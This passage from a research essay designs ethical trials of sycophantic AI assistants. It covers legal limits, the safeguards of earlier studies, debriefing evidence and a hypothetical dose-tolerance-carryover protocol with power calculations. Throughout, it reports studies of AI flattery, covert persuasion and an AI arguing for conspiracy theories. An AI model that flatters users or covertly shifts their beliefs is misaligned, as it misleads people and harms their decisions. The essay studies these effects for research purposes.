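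The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies whether or not a committee is involved. It gives extra protection to data about health, religion and political opinions, all of which people may mention to a chatbot. Researchers need a legal basis for using such data, often explicit consent, and should collect no more than they need. They also have to tell people what the data are for, which limits how vaguely they can describe the study. Chats about quarrels also contain information about other people, so topics that involve only the user are safer for privacy too.

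Secretly profiling people is even riskier. After the Zurich experiment, the data protection official told Swissinfo she was concerned about possible violations of Swiss law, particularly the apparent profiling of Reddit users.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must be one they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

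A trial in which an assistant is too optimistic about next Saturday's candle sales would almost certainly not cause significant harm, but one in which it encourages people to quit their jobs might.

The Act also exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". How far this helps depends on who runs the trial:

| Trial | Would the research exemption apply? |
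|---|---|
| A university steers an open model that only participants can use | Probably |
| A university adds flattering instructions to a commercial model | Less clear, because the underlying model also serves ordinary customers |
| A company varies flattery in its public assistant | Probably not, because the assistant is a commercial product |

A separate exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Neither exemption removes a researcher's duties under data protection law.

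### What the published trials did

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues had the most thorough safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute both approved it, and all participants gave informed consent. During every conversation they could press a "Report Harm" button, which ended the session and alerted the researchers. Each week they received educational material about their topics. At the end, the researchers explained the aims of the trial and gave participants resources on relationships with AI. About 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed taking part.

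People pressed the button only for technical problems. This is some evidence that the conversations did not cause acute distress, but people can report only harm they notice. In the same trial, friendlier assistants made people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, which people would not report as harm. Someone who enjoys being flattered is particularly unlikely to complain. The weekly material may also have weakened the effects, but the trial cannot show by how much because every group received it.

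Stanford University's review board approved the three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Participants gave informed consent but did not know which version of the assistant they had. The experiment focused on doubtful decisions, which made an effect easier to find but also increased the potential for harm. People with the sycophantic assistant reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other assistants' advice.

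The review boards at Yale and Columbia judged the eight-week persuasion study by Velez and colleagues exempt, although its assistant argued covertly against people's views. The consent form warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information. An automatic system alerted the researchers to sensitive or unsafe exchanges. In the earlier test about social media, the assistant was also instructed to drop its argument and offer help if a user showed any sign of distress.

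The paper describes its ethics procedures but doesn't mention a debriefing. That matters more for the test about social media than for the main study, where the average effect was tiny. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had heard the one-sided case were still about 0.1 SD less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health. The researchers had changed these people's beliefs covertly, whether or not the change made them more accurate.

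Velez and colleagues had also planned a second survey four weeks after the main study, but dropped it because the initial effect was so small. That was reasonable for a study of average persuasion. A trial of flattery should run its follow-up whatever the average effect, because the follow-up would also check whether a minority of participants had been harmed, which an average can hide.

### How well a debriefing corrects beliefs

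The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately made people believe falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. Afterwards, everyone the AI had misled learned of the deception and had a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims from the first. The study measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

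| Change in belief | GPT-4o without safeguards | Ordinary GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After the AI argued for the theory | +13.6 points | +11.9 points |
| After the corrective conversation | −19.2 points | −15.4 points |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 points | −3.2 points |

One participant began 49% confident that the government was controlling people's behaviour with aircraft trails. The first conversation raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

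On average, the correction more than reversed the increase in belief. But the researchers measured belief right after telling participants that the AI had deceived them, when they could easily guess which answer was expected. Everyone who had been misled got the correction, so there was no randomised comparison with misled people who didn't. The first conversation had also increased belief in conspiracy theories it never mentioned, but the correction addressed only specific claims the AI had made.

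A correction could also wear off faster than the original effect. Suppose flattery raises a person's certainty by 6 points and a corrective session lowers it by 8, leaving it 2 points below where it started. If half of the increase and a quarter of the decrease remain a month later, certainty is 3 − 2 = 1 point above the start, which a survey on the last day could not have shown.

Flattery may be harder to correct than a conspiracy theory because it may contain no false claim to rebut. An assistant that mentioned only the encouraging facts about a candle business, for example, said nothing false. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review, reports that a retraction is more likely to correct a false belief if it supplies an alternative account. For the candle seller, this would mean going through the discouraging evidence the assistant left out. Just telling the seller that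 the assistant was a flatterer might change their opinion of the assistant but leave the plan intact, much as the warning banner did with quarrels.

The review also describes a real-world campaign that reduced belief in misinformation among people with weak or moderate beliefs but not among those with strong ones. If beliefs strengthened by flattery respond the same way, a debriefing would be least effective for participants with the strongest beliefs, who would need it most.

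*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) compares exposing manipulation early with explaining it later. Participants received manipulative AI advice either with or without an interface that exposed its tactics. A debriefing then lowered both groups' opinion of the advice. The average intention to rely on it fell from about 4.2 to 3.6 in the group without the interface, and from about 3.2 to 2.8 in the group with it. Late disclosure helped, but less than showing people the tactics at the time. The ratings concern the advice, so they don't show whether people's beliefs about the subject recovered.

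### Limits on dose and topic

This evidence supports trials in which any false belief would be small, correctable and unlikely to lead to an irreversible act. Researchers could keep the effect small by capping the assistant's sycophancy, as rated by people, at the level of the most sycophantic assistant in wide use, which participants could already encounter at home. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic assistant would probably have exceeded this cap.

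A ceiling would prevent researchers from measuring what stronger flattery does, which would matter if a company later released a more flattering model. They might also miss the point at which users start to discount flattery. If that point is above the ceiling, the trial would show only a steady rise in flattery's effect.

Researchers should also forbid the assistant to invent facts. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average increase in belief in the conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Requiring accuracy therefore removes much of the risk, but not all of it. The remaining effect is arguably more relevant to sycophancy, which often works through a slanted choice of true facts. However, the trial would not measure the harm from flattering falsehoods.

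Participants should discuss topics on which a mistake would do little harm. The candle seller could discuss how many candles a market stall will sell on Saturday, with the researchers paying for the stall, but not whether to resign. Other suitable topics include a hobby project, a forecast or a choice between two inexpensive products. Medical treatment, debts, separations and suspicions about other people are too dangerous.

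Of all the restrictions, this one probably most limits what researchers can learn about ordinary users. People may care too little about Saturday's sales to want reassurance, and the strongest effects of sycophancy found so far involve quarrels and politics. A trial that found no effect on sales forecasts would therefore be weak evidence about how sycophancy affects people's beliefs about their marriages. Researchers could partly address this by choosing projects that participants had already started and cared about, as long as participants could easily reverse any decision.

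### When to stop, and when to correct

Some safeguards are needed during the trial. An assistant can switch to its normal behaviour as soon as a user seems distressed, as in the test by Velez and colleagues. Staff should read the conversations that the system flags, and an independent committee should be able to stop a dose or the whole trial. In a trial of 2,000 people, serious events would be too rare for a statistical test, so even one should trigger a review.

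A rule for milder changes must allow for noise. Suppose researchers move people to a neutral assistant when their certainty rises by more than 20 points. With the noise assumed earlier (an SD of 10 points), about 8% of people would exceed that threshold by chance at any one check. Requiring the rise to appear at two checks in a row reduces this to about 2%, but anyone who has really been affected then spends another week with the flattering assistant.

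Stopping rules also hide the large effects that researchers most need to detect. Suppose that, without a rule, 5 people in a group of 100 would rise by 40 points and the rest by 2, for an average of 3.9. If the rule stops those five after a 20-point rise and they stay there, the average is 2.9. If the researchers then drop them from the analysis, it is 2.0. Researchers should therefore keep surveying everyone, analyse people by their assigned dose and report separately how many in each group reached the stopping threshold. Even then, they would not know how far those five would have risen without the rule.

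The corrective session at the end should tell people which assistant they had, go through the evidence it left out and leave them free to keep their opinion. It creates a similar conflict, because once researchers have corrected a belief, they can no longer measure how long it would have lasted. Where the stakes are low, they could randomly assign people to have the session immediately or after a few weeks, and use the delayed group to measure how much of the effect lasts without a correction. People should know from the start that they might have to wait, and anyone whose beliefs have changed a lot should get the session at once.

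People who used the neutral assistant should have the same kind of session. If their certainty falls as much as the flattered group's, the session is making everyone more doubtful rather than undoing the effect of the flattery. That could be harmful, for example by talking someone out of a good plan. Another survey a month or more later would show whether the correction had lasted, and researchers should offer more help to anyone for whom it hadn't.

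### The people whom trials leave out

Researchers should not assign extra flattery to people with a history of psychosis or mania, people in an acute crisis or anyone under 18. They can ask about these before enrolment, but some people won't know they are at risk, and others may conceal it to get paid. If 1% of 2,000 applicants are at high risk and the questions identify 80% of them, 4 of the 20 will still get in, and about 2 of those will have the flattering assistant if half the participants do. The researchers still need stopping rules to protect those two, but two people are too few to tell them almost anything about the size of the risk.

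The biggest drawback of an ethical trial is that its safeguards exclude the people the third view is about. Researchers could include people at slightly higher risk, such as those who are lonely or sleeping badly, with weaker doses and closer supervision, to test whether the effect of flattery increases with risk. But extending any trend to people in a psychotic episode would be a guess.

Researchers could randomly offer a less flattering assistant to some vulnerable people who already use a flattering one. This gives nobody a higher dose and might help those who switch. This design would measure the effect of reducing flattery in people it may already have changed, so a lack of improvement would not show that the flattery had been harmless.

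Even reducing an assistant's agreeableness has risks. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of people who became distressed when a companion app shut down or changed. A trial with vulnerable users should therefore lower the dose gradually, with a clinician involved, and let participants go back to their old assistant.

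## A trial that could measure dose, tolerance and carryover together

If the effect of flattery levels off after a few weeks, users may have developed tolerance, so that each new week adds less. Or each new week may add as much as before while the effects of earlier weeks fade. A trial that ends when the flattery ends can't distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose the first week adds 0.03 SD to people's certainty about a plan. With tolerance alone, each later week adds 20% less than the week before, and nothing fades. With fading alone, every week adds 0.03 SD, but people also lose 20% of the effect built up over earlier weeks.

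| Total effect (SD) | 2 weeks of use | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks after stopping | 12 weeks after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance alone | 0.054 | 0.089 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Fading alone | 0.054 | 0.089 | 0.125 | 0.051 | 0.009 |

The totals are identical for as long as people keep using the assistant and differ only after they stop.

The protocol below would measure dose, tolerance and carryover in the same people. It is an original illustration, and nobody has run it. Other researchers could reasonably choose different numbers of doses, weeks or people.

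### Three random assignments

The participants are adults with a small project they care about but could easily change or drop, such as selling candles at a weekend market. Each participant discusses their project with an assistant for about ten minutes, four times a week for eight weeks.

In **stage one**, five groups get assistants with different doses of sycophancy, from 0 (neutral) to 4 (as sycophantic as any assistant in wide use). The scale stops there for ethical reasons. At higher doses, the assistant selects true facts more one-sidedly and endorses the user's view more readily. A second model rewrites every reply in plain statements with the same mildly friendly tone, to keep warmth and expressed confidence the same across groups.

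Human raters check the doses before the trial and every week during it, because pilot tests can fail to predict the doses people receive. Velez and colleagues tuned mirrored instructions for and against basic income until the assistant raised the subject in 30% and 23% of test conversations. In the trial, people had an average of 3.0 conversations mentioning basic income under one instruction and 1.8 under the other.

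A sixth group has no AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving such a group the same interface with the AI features disabled. These participants therefore write notes about their project in the chat window, so they spend as long on the task and think about the same subject as the other groups.

**Stage two** assigns people at doses 1 to 4 to receive their dose for two, four or eight weeks. Those assigned two or four weeks start with the neutral assistant and switch to their dose later, so that everyone has the same number of conversations and the sycophantic ones end in the same week.

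**In stage three**, after week eight, a random half of each sycophantic group switches to the neutral assistant and the other half continues as before. Conversations drop to one a week, and everyone completes a survey 1, 4, 8 and 12 weeks after the switch. Participants get the corrective session after the last survey, or immediately if their beliefs have changed a lot.

Stage three resembles a randomised-withdrawal trial, which doctors use when a long period on placebo would be hard to justify. *Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval* describes an early example that tested etanercept for childhood arthritis. All the children took the drug first. The researchers then randomly assigned those who had responded to continue or switch to a placebo, and watched for flare-ups. According to *Experimental designs for small randomised clinical trials*, this design is meant to find how long patients who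 respond should stay on a treatment.

A flattery trial should switch a random half of all participants, rather than first selecting responders, the people whose certainty rose most by week eight. Many of those people's ratings would be high by chance and would fall even without a switch. Including everyone also shows what would happen if a company changed its assistant for all its users.

| Part of the trial | What it estimates | Comparison |
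|---|---|---|
| Stage one | Effect of each dose at the end of week eight | Each dose group minus the neutral group, and the trend across all five |
| Stage one | Effect of using a neutral assistant at all | Neutral group minus no-AI group |
| Stage two | Growth of the effect with use | Eight-week users minus two-week users at the same dose |
| Stage three | Carryover | People switched to neutral minus people who had neutral throughout |
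| Stage three | Effect of continuing | People who kept their dose minus people who switched |
| Separate crossover | Immediate effect on mood and liking | The same person's ratings at two doses |

Because the trial combines the stages, stage one's estimate is an average over people who had two, four or eight weeks of sycophancy. It will understate the effect of eight weeks if the effect grows with longer exposure.

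The crossover uses 400 other people. Each person gets four doses in a balanced order, one a week, with a fresh topic each time. This sample gives a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 SD, even if ratings from different weeks correlate at only 0.27. Daza describes a finer-grained alternative, the micro-randomised trial, which randomises the treatment again at every decision point. For mood, each conversation could be a decision point.

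### One model for all three stages

A single mixed model can use every survey from the five groups with an assistant. For person i in week t,

certainty = β₀ + β₁ × t + Σₖ [(β₂ × doseₖ + β₃ × doseₖ × nₖ) × 0.5^((t − k) / h)] + uᵢ + vᵢ × t + error

The sum runs over every week k up to the present one, and doseₖ is the person's dose in that week. The terms mean the following:

- β₀ is average certainty at the start.
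- β₁ × t is the weekly drift that would occur with a neutral assistant, for instance because people learn more about their project.
- β₂ × doseₖ is what a person's first week at a dose adds to certainty.
- β₃ × doseₖ × nₖ is the interaction between dose and time, where nₖ is the number of sycophantic weeks the person had before week k. A negative β₃ means tolerance, and a positive one means that people are becoming more susceptible.
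- 0.5^((t − k) / h) is the decay term. It gives the share of week k's contribution that is left in week t, if the half-life is h weeks.
- uᵢ and vᵢ are the person's own starting level and drift, relative to the average.
- The error is whatever remains, such as a careless answer.

In the opening example, tolerance alone would give a negative β₃ and a very long half-life. Fading alone would give a β₃ of zero and a half-life of about three weeks. Researchers can fit the model with many values of h and keep the value that matches the data best.

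Kirk and colleagues' repeated-measures model also included dose, time, their interaction, and a separate starting level and slope for each person. It had no decay term and could not have estimated one, because those measurements stopped when the conversations did.

The model assumes that certainty rises in a straight line with dose. The researchers would first use MCP-Mod to check this assumption and replace the straight line if it fits badly. They should also try a version of the model in which part of the effect never fades.

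Jiang and Ding's analysis of crossover trials makes two other assumptions. The first is that people's answers don't depend on treatments they haven't received yet, so participants should not know when their assistant will change. The second is that a sequence of treatments has the same effect whenever it starts, which can fail if people get tired or used to the study. This trial can test the second assumption because the eight-week users start their dose in week one and the two-week users start in week seven. If flattery changes both groups' answers equally in their first two weeks, relative to the neutral group at the time, the starting date probably matters little.

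Surveys also need a fixed delay after the last conversation, and three days is reasonable. In an unplanned analysis, Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.099 SD among people who'd had an opening for the persuasive topic in the day before the final survey, 0.059 SD among those who'd had one in the week before, and 0.034 SD overall. People's own behaviour determined who was in these groups, so the pattern may not be due to fading. But if people are surveyed straight after a conversation, researchers could easily mistake a passing effect for a lasting one.

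### How many doses researchers can afford

For a comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here d is the difference to detect in SD, and r is the correlation between people's beliefs before and after. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 1.28 to 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Suppose 6,000 people finish the trial:

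| Difference to detect | Adjusted for starting beliefs (r = 0.7)? | People per group | Groups that 6,000 people would fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | No | 2,100 | 2 |
| 0.10 SD | Yes | 1,070 | 5 |
| 0.034 SD | No | 18,200 | 0 |
| 0.034 SD | Yes | 9,300 | 0 |

A trial would need more than 18,000 people to reliably detect an effect of 0.034 SD, the size Velez and colleagues found for covert persuasion, even if it compared only two doses.

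Even a total effect of 0.10 SD is too small for comparing neighbouring doses. If the effect rises in a straight line from zero to 0.10 SD across five doses, each step adds 0.025 SD, and detecting one step would take about 17,000 people per group. A trend test, which uses all five groups to detect whether certainty rises with dose, needs about 860 people per group. That is 20% fewer per group than comparing only the top and bottom doses, because the middle groups also contribute data. The five-dose trial still needs about 4,300 people in total, twice as many as a trial of the two extremes, but it can show the shape of the curve.

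The illustrative trial has a target of 1,070 finishers in each of its six groups, or about 6,400 in total. If 80% of participants finish, it has to start with about 8,000. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters and randomised 3,160 people. At that rate, recruiting 8,000 people would require about 12.6 million invitations, so an existing online panel would be more practical. Velez and colleagues paid up to $56 per person for eight weeks. At that rate, payments to 8,000 people would total up to about $450,000.

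Surveying people more times before the trial costs less than recruiting more people to get the same precision. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's attitude to basic income, among other things, and got a standard error of 0.018 SD, about half of what is usual for groups of that size. But beliefs about a new project are probably less stable than political attitudes, so the gain may be smaller.

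The guidelines for AI trials suggest a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the number of people needed per group from 1,070 to about 1,700. They allow a looser standard for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, so this trial would narrowly qualify.

Stages two and three have less power. Combining the four sycophantic doses gives about 1,430 people for each number of weeks, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 SD between two and eight weeks. If the figures in the opening example were averages over those doses, the difference would be 0.07 SD and the chance of detecting it would be about 75%.

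For carryover, suppose 70% of those who started still answer after three months. With tolerance alone, the average effect left in the switched half would be 0.09 SD, and the trial would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting it. That chance falls to about 73% if starting beliefs correlate at only 0.5 with beliefs five months later. The trial could show whether the effect persists or disappears, but it could not measure a half-life precisely.

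### Dropout and non-use

A realistic guess is that 80% of participants will finish. In the study by Velez and colleagues, 81% of each group answered the final survey. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 155 of 183 people completed three weeks, and 133 of those (73% of the original group) answered another survey four weeks later.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 10% of people without AI dropped out, compared with 15.7% of those with an assistant. People without AI had only two surveys to complete, so it was easier for them to stay. In the proposed trial, asking the no-AI group to write notes as often as the others chat should make the groups' workloads more alike.

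Drug trials have a useful discipline for such problems. Daza summarises international guidance, known as ICH E9(R1), that asks researchers to list events that could interfere with the measurements and decide how to handle them. For this trial, the list might be:

| Event | Main analysis | Additional analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stops using the assistant | Keep surveying them and count them at their assigned dose | Estimate the effect of the dose people actually received |
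| Someone also uses another chatbot | Count them at their assigned dose | Adjust for the use they report |
| A safety rule moves someone to the neutral assistant | Count them at their assigned dose | Report how many this affected at each dose |
| The project ends | Ask how it would go if they restarted it | Compare how many projects ended at each dose |

Flattery may keep people working on a failing project, so dropping everyone whose project had ended would remove more doubters from the neutral group than from the flattered group.

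Estimating the effect of the dose received also needs care. Velez and colleagues' calculation for people who had a persuasive conversation assumes that the instruction affected no one else. This is doubtful for sycophancy, because a user who never gets an openly flattering reply may still get a slanted choice of facts.

### Other chatbots and model updates

Participants can also use ChatGPT outside the trial. Suppose everyone has 30% of their conversations about the project with an outside assistant at dose 2. The neutral group's average dose is then 0.6 instead of 0, and the top group's is 3.4 instead of 4. The gap shrinks by 30%, so a true effect of 0.10 SD would be measured as about 0.07 SD, and detecting it would take about twice as many people.

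A ban on other chatbots would be hard to enforce, and tracking people's browsing would be intrusive. It is better to give participants less reason to leave the trial's assistant. Velez and colleagues asked people who already used AI to bring a document, written by their usual assistant, that described their preferences. A flattery trial could do the same, but would have to delete requests such as "be encouraging" because those would change the dose. Asking participants each week about other chatbots would show how much they still used them.

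Model updates are easier to prevent. The three-week sycophancy experiment did so by using one dated version of GPT-4o throughout. An open model run on the researchers' own computers is safer still, because no company can withdraw it.

Changing the platform for everyone at once keeps the groups comparable but can confound the measurement of tolerance. If the effect had grown after Velez and colleagues added their news story and suggested topics, nobody could have told whether repetition or the new features caused it. Enrolling people in waves would help, because a change on one date would reach some participants in their second week and others in their sixth.

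### What to register beforehand

The plan should name certainty about the project at the end of week eight as the one main outcome. It should also specify the candidate dose curves, how to handle each event in the table above, the safety rules and the smallest effect that would matter. The follow-up should go ahead whatever the week-eight results are.

The trial should also name subgroups, such as people who are lonely or sleeping badly. According to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself. If a quarter of this trial's participants belonged to the subgroup, the extra effect of the top dose on them would have to be about 0.21 SD for the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

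The third view also predicts that beliefs will vary more at higher doses, even if nobody can identify in advance who is at risk. If flattery shifted the beliefs of 5% of people upward by 1 SD and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by 0.05 SD, and the variance remaining after adjusting for starting beliefs would rise by about 9%. The trial would have less than a 50% chance of detecting this increase in variance, even when comparing all four sycophantic groups with the neutral one.

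### Which results would favour which view

If the top and neutral groups ended with the same average certainty, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.06 to 0.06 SD. That would count against an average effect of 0.10 SD but not against one of 0.034 SD, and it would provide little information about a small minority.

Stage three offers a sharper test of whether users correct for flattery. In the model from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, users subtract the slant they expect, so someone used to a flattering assistant might keep subtracting after it became neutral. The bold investor in the earlier example, still expecting a $100 slant, would take an honest recommendation of $500 to mean $400 and invest $550 instead of $600. People who switched would then become less sure of their original view than people who had the neutral assistant throughout, an effect that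 boredom with the compliments would not produce.

| Result | View it favours |
|---|---|
| Certainty rises with dose, is higher after eight weeks than after two, and stays high three months after the switch | Use compounds the distortion |
| Certainty rises with dose and weeks of use, but returns to the neutral group's level within a month of the switch | Use compounds the distortion, but only while it continues |
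| Certainty rises in the first two weeks, later weeks add little, and the total lasts | Partly each: flattery distorts beliefs, but users develop tolerance |
| Certainty rises early, then falls below the neutral group's after the switch | Users correct for flattery |
| Certainty peaks at a middle dose | Users correct for obvious flattery but not for mild flattery |
| The average is flat, and beliefs vary equally at every dose | Users correct for flattery, though a small minority could still be at risk |
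| The average is nearly flat, but certainty rises steeply in a subgroup named beforehand | A minority bears the risk |
| The average is nearly flat and beliefs vary more at higher doses, but no named subgroup explains it | A minority bears the risk, but researchers can't yet identify it |
| All five assistant groups end equally far above the no-AI group | None: talking to an assistant makes people surer, whatever its sycophancy |
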